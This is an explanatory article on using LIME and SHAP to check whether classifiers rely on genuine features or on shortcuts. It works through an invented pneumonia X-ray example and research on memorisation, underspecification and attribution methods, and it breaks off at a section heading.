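# Using LIME and SHAP to test whether a classifier learned sensible features or overfitted the commonest groups in its data

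## What does it mean for a classifier to use the right features, or to overfit a dominant cluster?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, published in 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) are methods for explaining a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Auditors use the scores to check whether a model bases its answers on evidence a knowledgeable person would accept, or on a pattern that merely holds in most of its training examples.

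A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or pneumonia and healthy lungs. Instead of writing the rule themselves, developers gather examples whose correct class (the label) they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error on those examples. They keep a second set of labelled examples, the test data, out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of test examples it classifies correctly once trained.

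A feature is a part of the input that can be given a score, such as a column of a table, a word, or a patch of an image. A feature attribution is a set of these scores, one for each feature. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) make the usual distinction between local explanations, which explain one prediction, and global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over many inputs. LIME and SHAP produce local explanations, which users can combine into global ones.

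### A pneumonia classifier and a scanner tag

Suppose a classifier takes two features from each chest X-ray. One is lung opacity (O), a cloudy patch that pneumonia often produces. The other is a tag (T) that one scanner prints on its images. The numbers below are invented, but *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a similar real case. A pneumonia model did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

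In the invented case there are 1,000 training images. Opacity appears in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, whatever the tag.

| Group | Training images | With opacity | Model's verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tag | 490 | 441 | ill | 100% |
| Ill, no tag | 10 | 9 | healthy | 0% |
| Healthy, no tag | 490 | 49 | healthy | 100% |
| Healthy, tag | 10 | 1 | ill | 0% |

The model outputs a pneumonia probability of 0.95 for an image with both O and T, 0.80 for T alone, 0.15 for O alone and 0.05 for neither. Anything above 0.5 counts as ill. Opacity raises the probability by 0.15 when the tag is present and 0.10 when it is absent, but never moves it across the threshold, so the tag alone determines every classification.

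The tag is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no valid connection to it. Many papers call this a "spurious correlation". A group, as in the table, is all the examples that share a class and either have or lack a given shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Here the overall accuracy is 98% and the worst-group accuracy is 0%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of AI agents that choose between tools, follows a framework by Sagawa and colleagues (2019) and measures error instead, subtracting the average error from the worst group's error. For the pneumonia model, that gap is 100 − 2 = 98 percentage points.

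### Three faults that look alike

In the textbook sense, overfitting means fitting patterns in the training sample that do not hold in new data. This model has not overfitted its two big groups in that sense, because the link between tag and illness will hold in new data from the same scanners. People tend to use "overfitting" for three separate faults.

**Using a shortcut that works in the majority groups.** The table shows this fault, which careless training did not cause. Of the 58 patients whose images have a tag but no opacity, 49 (84%) are ill; of the 58 whose images have opacity but no tag, 9 (16%) are. The model's outputs for these groups, 0.80 and 0.15, are close to those shares. No rule using only these two features could classify more than 980 of the 1,000 images correctly. A model that used opacity alone would be right 90% of the time, both overall and in every group.

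Ordinary testing misses the fault for the same reason. Developers normally split their data at random into training and test sets, so both come from the same distribution. A thousand new images from the same scanners would again contain about 490, 10, 490 and 10 in the four groups. The tag model would again score 98% and beat the opacity model by eight points, so a developer who chose by test accuracy would choose the wrong model. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels or by position, and no test with the same layout can distinguish these rules. When the researchers changed the positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

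Collecting more data helps only if a larger share of the images have the tag without the illness or the illness without the tag. On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, the tag model scores 50% and the opacity model still scores 90%. But building that set requires knowing about the tag and having enough images from the small groups. Delzer and Bender worked with the same 49/1/1/49 percentage split. Their validation set, the held-out data they used to choose among models, had 200 images, so each small group had two, and accuracy on two images can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

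**Memorising the rare exceptions.** The invented model gets its 20 exceptions wrong even in training. A large neural network would usually get them right, because it can memorise each one from details peculiar to that image. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) measures memorisation as the probability a model gives to an example's correct label when trained with that example, minus the probability when trained without it. A large difference means the model has learned the example itself but little else that would have predicted its label.

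*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains that training can end up with a shortcut plus memorised exceptions, rather than the real pattern, because the shortcut leaves fewer examples to memorise. In the pneumonia data, a network that uses the tag must memorise 20 images to reach a perfect training score. One that uses opacity must memorise 100, because opacity misleads in a tenth of the cases.

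Bayat and colleagues then isolated the effect of memorisation in a simulation. They used a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, and scaled it up so that the model would learn it faster than the real feature. When the inputs contained only these two features, the model learned the shortcut first, but its errors on the minority of examples where the shortcut was wrong then pushed it towards the real feature, and it ended up doing well on both groups. When each input also carried its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the minority. Its training error fell to zero, which left no errors to push it towards the real feature, and it failed on new minority examples. On this account, a shortcut does the most damage when the model also memorises the exceptions, and the perfect training score hides the problem.

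Later work is consistent with this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced a network's memorisation of minority examples to a small portion of its neurons, which had little effect on how it classified the majority. One of Delzer and Bender's networks classified every training image correctly, including those from small groups, but its accuracy on new images from its worst group was only 1.8%. Memorisation is not always harmful, though, because a model can memorise a few wrong labels and still learn the true pattern from the rest of the data.

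**Fitting the dominant cluster and behaving arbitrarily elsewhere.** Suppose a dozen of the 1,000 X-rays show small children. The adult images form a dominant cluster, a set of similar examples that makes up a large share of the training data. They determine nearly all of the average error but may not determine how the model handles a child's X-ray. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps of training. The models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviours.

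The effect can change an individual patient's predicted diagnosis. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical image classifiers, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish almost none of the models in a set by accuracy. Yet the share of cases on which the models disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one combination of blood-cell images and network design to 50% for one on breast ultrasound.

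That study did not ask whether the disputed cases were the rare ones, but two others suggest they might be. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) found that models disagree more about inputs in sparser regions of the data. In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine sensor tasks with ten seeds each. Error varied more from seed to seed in ranges of values with fewer examples (rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.95). Their models predict quantities such as air pollution, not classes, so the result applies to classifiers only by analogy.

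Retraining with different seeds helps to tell the faults apart. A shortcut that works on the training data should produce the same errors with every seed, whereas arbitrary behaviour produces different ones. Memorisation appears as a gap, within the rare groups, between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. The faults are not completely separate, since D'Amour and colleagues found that a change of seed alone can yield models with different shortcuts. Still, "overfitting a dominant cluster" is best read as the shortcut fault or the arbitrary one, because memorisation, which is overfitting in the strict sense, overfits the exceptions.

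### What makes a feature right

By three different standards, the tag is clearly a wrong feature and opacity a right one. First, radiologists accept opacity as a reason to diagnose pneumonia, so it is a human-aligned feature, meaning one that informed people accept as a valid reason for the label. Second, opacity is causally connected to the label, because the disease produces it. Third, it will still predict pneumonia in other hospitals. The tag fails all three standards, but other features meet some and fail others.

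D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors draw around lesions they suspect are cancerous. The connection is causal, since doctors draw the markings because a lesion looks suspicious, and the ink may even reflect information that the photograph lacks. But the markings are useless to a classifier that is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

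Waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do, so the background of a photograph would still help a classifier tell them apart in new pictures. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call such a correlation world-induced. They distinguish it from correlations that arise from how the data were collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. They still count the background as spurious because the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. Geirhos and colleagues likewise concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious.

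Human acceptance is a less reliable standard than it seems. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Sets of similar images, not attribution scores, showed which features the AI had used. The scenery was irrelevant, and participants had been warned in an instruction video that too much similarity between the images raises doubts about robustness. Even so, 40 of the 59 rated the AI about the same whether or not it appeared to use the scenery. Another 14 preferred it to use the scenery, and five preferred it not to. The participants were volunteers from a university pool, and railway engineers might have been stricter. People could also reject a feature that is useful. In medicine, the aim may be to outperform people, so a feature that no radiologist uses could still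 be a good one.

The third standard has a practical advantage for an auditor, because data from a new setting can show whether a classifier meets it. The causal standard requires knowledge of how the data came about, and the human standard requires a judgement. An attribution doesn't provide the new data, the knowledge or the judgement. At best it identifies the features a model used, and the auditor has to decide what standard to judge them by.

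### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct.

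The pneumonia model relies on the tag, so a heatmap that highlights the tag is faithful even though it looks absurd. A heatmap that highlights the cloudy patch looks medically sensible, but it would lead an auditor to approve a model that misses every ill patient without a tag.

Researchers measure plausibility and faithfulness differently. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) scores plausibility by how closely an explanation agrees with the passages that people marked as reasons for the label. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers usually use erasure instead. They remove the highest-scoring features and check that the output changes a lot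 (comprehensiveness), or keep only those features and check that it changes little (sufficiency).

On an X-ray with both features, the pneumonia model outputs 0.95. Removing the tag lowers the output to 0.15, while removing the opacity lowers it only to 0.80, so a faithful attribution for this image must rank the tag far above the opacity. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. In this model, removing the opacity lowers the output by 0.15 when the tag is present and by 0.10 when it is absent, and a single score for the opacity can't show both effects. LIME and SHAP use different rules to combine the two numbers into one score.

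## How does LIME explain a prediction, and how does it summarise a whole model?

LIME gives each feature a score by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a weighted sum near one input. Their program makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the outputs. The weights in that sum are the feature scores that explain the prediction. The program uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of classifier.

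### From altered copies to weights

LIME describes the input separately from the classifier, using parts that a person can recognise, because many classifiers compute with quantities that mean nothing to a reader, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). Ribeiro and colleagues call this description an interpretable representation. The parts are the distinct words in a text, or the superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels) in an image. LIME marks each part 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing, so the original input is a row of ones.

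The program then makes copies with a random number of randomly chosen parts missing. To remove a part, it deletes the word or fills the patch with grey. *LIME*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, uses the sentence "I hate this movie", whose copies include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". If the probability of a negative review drops whenever "hate" is missing and barely changes otherwise, "hate" will get nearly all the weight.

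A copy that has lost most of its parts is poor evidence of how the classifier behaves near the original. LIME therefore weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The paper suggests cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. The documentation for the authors' LIME software instead gives cosine distance and a width of 0.25 as the defaults for images. With those settings, the paper's formula gives a weight of 0.96 to a copy that keeps 90% of its patches, 0.25 to one that keeps half, and 0.0006 to one that keeps a tenth.

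The explanation ξ(x) of an input x is the simple model g that minimises the sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy z, z′ is that copy's row of ones and zeros, and πₓ(z) is its distance weight. L is the sum of the simple model's squared errors, with errors on copies near x weighted most, so minimising it favours an explanation that is faithful to the classifier around x. Ω penalises complexity. In the paper, it is zero for an explanation with at most K features and infinite for a longer one. Without this limit, the explanation of a long document could have hundreds of weights.

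Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates. It uses Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty so that features enter the model one after another, and takes K of them. It then refits their weights by weighted least squares, without the penalty. Unlike the paper's method, the software by default adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise takes those with the largest weights in a fit on all features. Its final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks weights slightly but doesn't set them to zero.

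LIME treats tables differently, because most classifiers require a value in every column. By default, the software divides each numerical column into quarters of the training data and treats each quarter as a category. It then makes copies of the row by drawing replacement categories as often as they occur in training. A column is marked 1 if the copy has the same category as the original row. Because the replacements are drawn from the whole training set, most copies of an unusual row contain typical values, and only the distance weights make the explanation local.

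### The weights for the pneumonia model

Suppose an ill patient's X-ray has two parts, a tag and a visible cloudy patch (an opacity). Keeping or hiding each part gives four possible copies. If all four count equally, the weighted sum that best fits the classifier's predictions is 0.0375 + 0.775 × tag + 0.125 × opacity, where each variable is 1 if the part is kept and 0 if it is hidden.

| Parts left in the image | Classifier's output | Fitted sum |
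|---|---|---|
| Tag and opacity | 0.95 | 0.9375 |
| Tag only | 0.80 | 0.8125 |
| Opacity only | 0.15 | 0.1625 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.0375 |

The tag raises the output by 0.80 when opacity is present and by 0.75 when it is absent, so its weight is the average, 0.775. Opacity's weight, 0.125, is likewise the average of its two effects, 0.15 and 0.10. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that, for any number of parts, an equal-weight fit gives each part a weight equal to its mean effect over all combinations of the others, called the Banzhaf value. Replacing two effects with one number makes the fitted sum wrong by 0.0125 in every row, but the tag still ranks far above opacity, as a faithful attribution requires.

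LIME normally gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. With Euclidean distance and σ = 1, a copy that lacks one part has a weight of 0.37 and the empty copy 0.14, which changes the scores to 0.787 and 0.137. As σ shrinks, the scores approach 0.80 and 0.15, the drops in output when one part alone is removed from the original. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that these single-removal scores, Banzhaf values and the Shapley values used by SHAP all correspond to particular ways of weighting the copies. LIME's exponential formula is a rule of thumb and is harder to analyse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats the choice of nearby copies as a modelling assumption, because different weightings give different attributions.

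The choice of kernel width hardly matters for the pneumonia model because its two features hardly interact. But for a classifier that output 0.95 when both features were present and 0.05 otherwise, an equal-weight fit would give each feature a coefficient of 0.45, while a very narrow kernel would give each 0.90.

The explanation also depends on whether the user sets f to be a probability or a yes-or-no verdict, both of which Ribeiro and colleagues allow. Because the tag alone determines this model's verdicts, an equal-weight fit to them gives the tag a weight of 1 and opacity a weight of 0. An auditor who saw only the fit to the probabilities might wrongly conclude that opacity affects some diagnoses.

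The model's reliance on the tag is harder to detect when an ill patient's image has opacity but no tag. The model misses the illness because the tag is absent, but LIME can only grey out patches that are there. It would give opacity a weight of 0.10 and the empty corner a weight of zero, so the explanation wouldn't point to the tag. If the same data came as a table with a column for the tag, LIME could replace "no" with "yes", and the equal-weight score for "no tag" would be −0.775. So for images and texts, a shortcut is easiest to see in examples that contain it, and the model often gets those examples right.

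### How well LIME recovers the features a model uses

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations were faithful by using classifiers whose features they already knew. They used two sets of product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, each with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. On each set they trained a logistic regression and a decision tree that used at most ten words for any review. They then used each explanation method to pick ten words and measured recall, the share of the words used by the classifier that appeared in the explanation.

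LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both datasets, and the alternatives did worse. One of them, a greedy procedure, repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed. It did especially badly on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the words a simple word-based model uses. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because recall does not depend on their size, sign or order, and listing words the model does not use does not lower it. The test also suited LIME, because the classifiers' features were the same words that LIME switched on and off. A deep network has no such list of features to check against.

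Later theory partly supports the result. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that when the model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to its gradient (how steeply the output changes with each feature), but they also found that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they showed that the default version for tables ignores columns that a linear model does not use, but produces misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into boxes, as decision trees do. The 2016 recall test on trees does not contradict this, because its features were the presence of words rather than binned columns. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that LIME's explanations make sense for linear models and simple shape detectors.

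One of the two limits Ribeiro and colleagues name is that some behaviour can't be expressed with the chosen parts. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of patches can't explain because the tone covers the whole image. LIME would have the same difficulty with an X-ray classifier that recognised a hospital by the overall contrast of its scans, a shortcut an auditor would want to find.

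The other limit is that a weighted sum may fit badly even close to the input. Users can check this with the R² that the software reports, which measures how well the sum matches the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. A perfect fit scores 1, and the equal-weight fit for the pneumonia image scores 0.999. The blog post describes a more direct check on a classifier that sorted messages into atheism and Christianity. The classifier gave one message a 0.57 probability of atheism, and LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words brought the probability close to 0.31, the result of subtracting their weights from 0.57. Neither check would catch the sepia problem, because a sum can fit the patchwork copies well and still leave out the feature that matters.

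In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) reviewed dozens of later variants of LIME, many of them designed to stop explanations from changing between runs. They found no agreed standard for evaluating the variants. Half had no public code, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. *LIME-LLM* (2026), one of the more recent variants, replaces random word deletion, which produces broken sentences, with fluent rewrites. It weights each rewrite by its similarity to the original text, averaging one score for shared words and one for meaning.

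### Choosing examples to represent the whole model

Each LIME explanation covers only one prediction, and it is impractical to read a thousand of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick (SP-LIME), which chooses a small number, B, of examples for a person to inspect.

It begins by explaining every example and putting the results in a matrix W, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of example i. The importance of a feature is the square root of its column total:

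Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of examples is the summed importance of all features that have a non-zero weight in at least one of them, with each feature counted once. The paper's example has five documents and five words. After the second document, the third adds no new words, but the fifth does. The second and fifth together cover every word but one.

Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so SP-LIME builds the set greedily, adding the example that raises coverage most at each step. Because coverage is submodular, meaning that the gain from adding an example never increases as the set grows, the greedy set always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible coverage. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) gives the exact bound for a set of k items as 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ, which is 75% for two items and 67% for five. The guarantee applies only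 to coverage, and a set can have high coverage without representing the model.

Suppose there are 1,004 examples, and each explanation has a single feature with a weight of 1. Feature A appears in 900 of them, B in 100 and C in 4. Their importances are √900 = 30, √100 = 10 and √4 = 2. An auditor who views one example sees A, and one who views two sees A and B. Those two examples cover 40 of the total importance of 42, or 95%, even though C is missing. An auditor who can view only a few examples will therefore see the features of the dominant clusters first.

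Two parts of the design reduce this effect. The square root cuts A's advantage over C from 225:1 to 15:1. More importantly, a second example with feature A adds nothing, so the third pick must be one of the four with feature C. Three examples chosen at random would include one of those four about 1.2% of the time. In the 2016 experiments, both real and simulated users were better at choosing between two classifiers when SP-LIME picked the examples than when the examples were chosen at random.

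SP-LIME can still miss rare groups. A text classifier may use thousands of words, and ten explanations of ten words each can show at most 100. Any word with a total weight above 4 ranks above C, so C may never appear. A rare group may also have no feature of its own. In the pneumonia data, one image with both tag and opacity covers both features, so showing any of the 20 patients whom the model misclassifies would add no coverage. The coverage rule favours new features whether or not the model's predictions are right, so it can miss errors caused by familiar features.

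van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested the importance formula itself. They argued that it favours words such as "the", which can collect a large total from many tiny weights. They trained one neural network to recognise positive and negative sentences and another to sort messages into 20 topics, then deleted words from each text in order of LIME's global importance. The networks' confidence fell only slightly faster than when the words were random, and the first few deletions did no more damage than random ones.

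Two other formulas did better. One divides a word's total weight by the number of explanations that contain it. The other reduces the importance of words whose weights are spread over many classes. In the example above, the first of these would give A, B and C the same importance of 1, so the dominant cluster would lose its advantage. But it would also give full importance to a word with one large weight in a single text. The networks tested were small by today's standards, but the bias towards common words comes from the original formula and would affect any model.

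SP-LIME also has practical limits. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that it needs an explanation of every example before it can choose any. In 2016, one explanation took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees but about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network, so explaining 1,000 images would have taken about a week. Ribeiro and colleagues also left the procedure for images unfinished, because a patch in one picture has no natural counterpart in another. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues observe in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) that SP-LIME does not report how many examples each chosen explanation represents, so a reader can't tell whether an explanation represents 900 examples or four.

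*ExplainReduce* instead keeps the fitted models themselves and looks for a few that together reproduce the classifier's outputs. In one version, coverage is the share of examples that at least one of the chosen models predicts within a set error. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that, for many problems, as few as five models were enough. Because this coverage counts examples rather than features, it can favour dominant clusters even more strongly than SP-LIME does. If the four examples with feature C needed a model of their own, adding it would raise coverage by only 0.4 percentage points. However, the method can identify the examples that none of the chosen models fits, which Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest using to detect outliers.

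## How does SHAP divide a prediction among features, and what does its global summary show?

SHAP scores features with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The rule pays each member the amount by which the earnings rise when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join. SHAP treats the features as the members and the classifier's output as the earnings.

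### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has n players and a function v, where v(S) is what a subset S of the players can earn without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i. The last bracket is the rise in earnings when i joins S. The weight in front of it is the share of the n! arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

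*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a sickness score as an example. The score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, counting fever first adds 5, and counting cough next subtracts 3. In the other order, the two amounts swap. Each symptom's share is its average over the two orders, (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the shares add up to the score of 2.

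Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies all four of these axioms. The shares add up to what the whole team earns (efficiency). Players who contribute equally to every subset get equal shares (symmetry). A player who never changes the earnings gets nothing (null player). If the players take part in two games, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two games (additivity).

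Lundberg and Lee carried this result over to explanations. They considered every method that explains a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature, a class that includes LIME, and showed that only Shapley values have three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the scores add up to the model's output. An equal-weight LIME fit to the sickness score gives each symptom a weight of 1 but adds a constant of 2, so it predicts 4 for a patient whose score is 2.
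- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if developers change a model so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, its score cannot fall.

In two small user studies, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in simple cases like the sickness score. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with competing methods. The participants knew exactly how these toy models worked, so the result supports the division rule, but it doesn't help with the harder question of what output to assign a classifier when some of its features are missing.

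### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the classifier's expected output when only the features in S are known. Most classifiers cannot run with missing values, so SHAP fills them in from a set of other examples, called reference data or background data. In the usual version, SHAP keeps the known features, copies the rest from one reference example and runs the classifier, then repeats this for every reference example and averages the outputs.

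Suppose the pneumonia classifier takes the tag and the opacity as two yes-or-no columns, and all 1,000 training images serve as reference data. With nothing known, the average output is 0.497. Now take an image that has both features. If only the tag is known, half of the references supply opacity and half do not, so the average is (0.95 + 0.80)/2 = 0.875. If only the opacity is known, it is (0.95 + 0.15)/2 = 0.55. With two features there are two arrival orders, so each score is the mean of two effects:

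Tag: ½ [(0.875 − 0.497) + (0.95 − 0.55)] = 0.389

Opacity: ½ [(0.55 − 0.497) + (0.95 − 0.875)] = 0.064

The scores add up to 0.453, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. They are about half of LIME's equal-weight scores, 0.775 and 0.125, because LIME compares an image that has the feature with one that lacks it, whereas SHAP compares the image with a population in which half already have the feature. Using different reference data, such as images from a single cluster, would therefore change the SHAP scores.

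Like LIME on tabular data, SHAP can also score the absence of the tag. For an image with opacity but no tag, the tag column gets −0.399, because half of the references have a tag and the output rises sharply when their value is substituted.

### Kernel SHAP

The formula requires the value of every subset. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so for most models SHAP has to estimate the scores. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, does this with LIME's own procedure, a weighted linear regression on altered copies of the input. It drops LIME's penalty on complexity and replaces the distance weights. With M features, a copy that keeps s of them gets the weight

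π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME would give the copy with one feature almost no weight, because it is so far from the original. But a feature's effect when it arrives first matters as much to the Shapley value as its effect when it arrives last.

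The weight is infinite for the empty copy and the full copy, so the regression must fit both exactly. The constant therefore equals the average output, and the scores add up to the prediction minus that average.

The pneumonia image shows how the regression then arrives at Shapley values. The tag alone raises the average output by 0.378, and the opacity alone raises it by 0.053. These add up to 0.431, but the scores must add up to 0.453, so 0.022 is left over. Because the two one-feature copies have equal weights, splitting the remainder equally gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Adding 0.011 to each score gives 0.389 for the tag and 0.064 for the opacity, as before.

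With more features, the weights have to correct for the number of subsets of each size. As Lundberg and Lee explain, the Shapley value is a difference between averages, and least squares produces averages, so the right weights can make the two equal. Equal weights would give Banzhaf values instead. For one of ten features, subsets with four or five of the other nine make up 49% of the Banzhaf average because there are so many of them. They make up only 20% of the Shapley value, because a feature is equally likely to be added in any of the ten positions.

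Kernel SHAP samples the copies and runs the model on each sampled copy once per reference example. With 2,000 copies and 100 references, one explanation requires running the model 200,000 times. The sampling also makes the results vary. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explained two fixed models on a small diabetes dataset five times each, using a new random set of 100 references each time. Two runs agreed on the three highest-scoring features in 77% of comparisons.

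### Two ways to fill in absent features

Copying absent features from any reference example is an approximation that Lundberg and Lee took from earlier methods. Their definition uses the expected output *given* the known features. If the known feature is opacity, only reference examples with opacity should count, and 88% of those also have the tag. For convenience, Lundberg and Lee assumed that the features are independent, which ignores such links.

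The simpler method is independent replacement, which papers also call marginal, interventional or off-manifold. The method that follows the definition is conditional replacement, also called observational or on-manifold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that they agree only when the features really are independent. In the pneumonia data they are far from it:

| Features known | Average output, independent | Average output, conditional |
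|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Tag | 0.875 | 0.933 |
| Opacity | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| Both | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Conditional replacement gives the tag 0.264 and the opacity 0.189. The opacity's score has tripled, although the model is the same. Most of the change comes from the third row. Once the opacity is known, most of the images used to fill in the missing value also have a tag, which raises the output. SHAP attributes this increase to the opacity because the opacity predicts the tag.

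*RelShap* (2026) works out the size of such a transfer for a weighted sum of two features, one of which completely determines the other. If the calculation accounts for this dependence, exactly half of the determined feature's score moves to the feature that determines it.

Under conditional replacement, a feature can get credit even when the model ignores it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a model that outputs its first feature and ignores its second, on data where the two are always equal. Conditional replacement divides the credit equally between them. Similarly, the pneumonia model's yes-or-no verdicts depend only on the tag, but conditional replacement gives the tag 0.308 and the opacity 0.192, while independent replacement gives them 0.5 and 0. This doesn't break the null-player axiom, which applies to the game rather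 than to the classifier. Under conditional replacement, knowing the opacity changes the expected verdict, even though the classifier never uses it.

#### The case for independent replacement

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe what causes a program's output, and that those causes are its inputs. Setting one input to a value and leaving the others unchanged shows its effect. Whether opacity and tags occur together in hospitals is a fact about the world outside the program. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is the correct definition of SHAP, in place of the one they gave, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates made it worse.

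Their experiments support independent replacement less than the argument does. They used linear models and defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times its value's distance from the mean. Independent replacement came close to these scores, and conditional replacement often did not. But independent replacement computes that formula for a linear model, so the test was bound to favour it.

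#### The case for conditional replacement

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that independent replacement splices examples together into inputs that could never occur. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be unreliable. In one test, they generated data with 20 features that normally moved together, plus 1% of outliers in which the first five features broke the pattern. A detector found the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation had to rank those five features highest. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so when the data had little noise, and two thirds when it had more, because the splicing also broke the pattern and created new outliers. Explanations that used conditional replacement failed far less often.

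They also trained a neural network to predict who earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the column for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Under independent replacement, the score for sex fell to zero in the adjusted network, but under conditional replacement, the explanations for both networks were similar. The zero is correct as a measure of whether the network uses that column. It is misleading as a measure of whether the network still treats men and women differently, because it can do so through other columns that reveal a person's sex.

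*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues that a model can match the true function on every realistic input and still get very different Shapley values from that function, because the two behave differently on unrealistic inputs. It proposes a compromise that replaces feature values independently, but only within the region where the data lie.

#### Which one an audit needs

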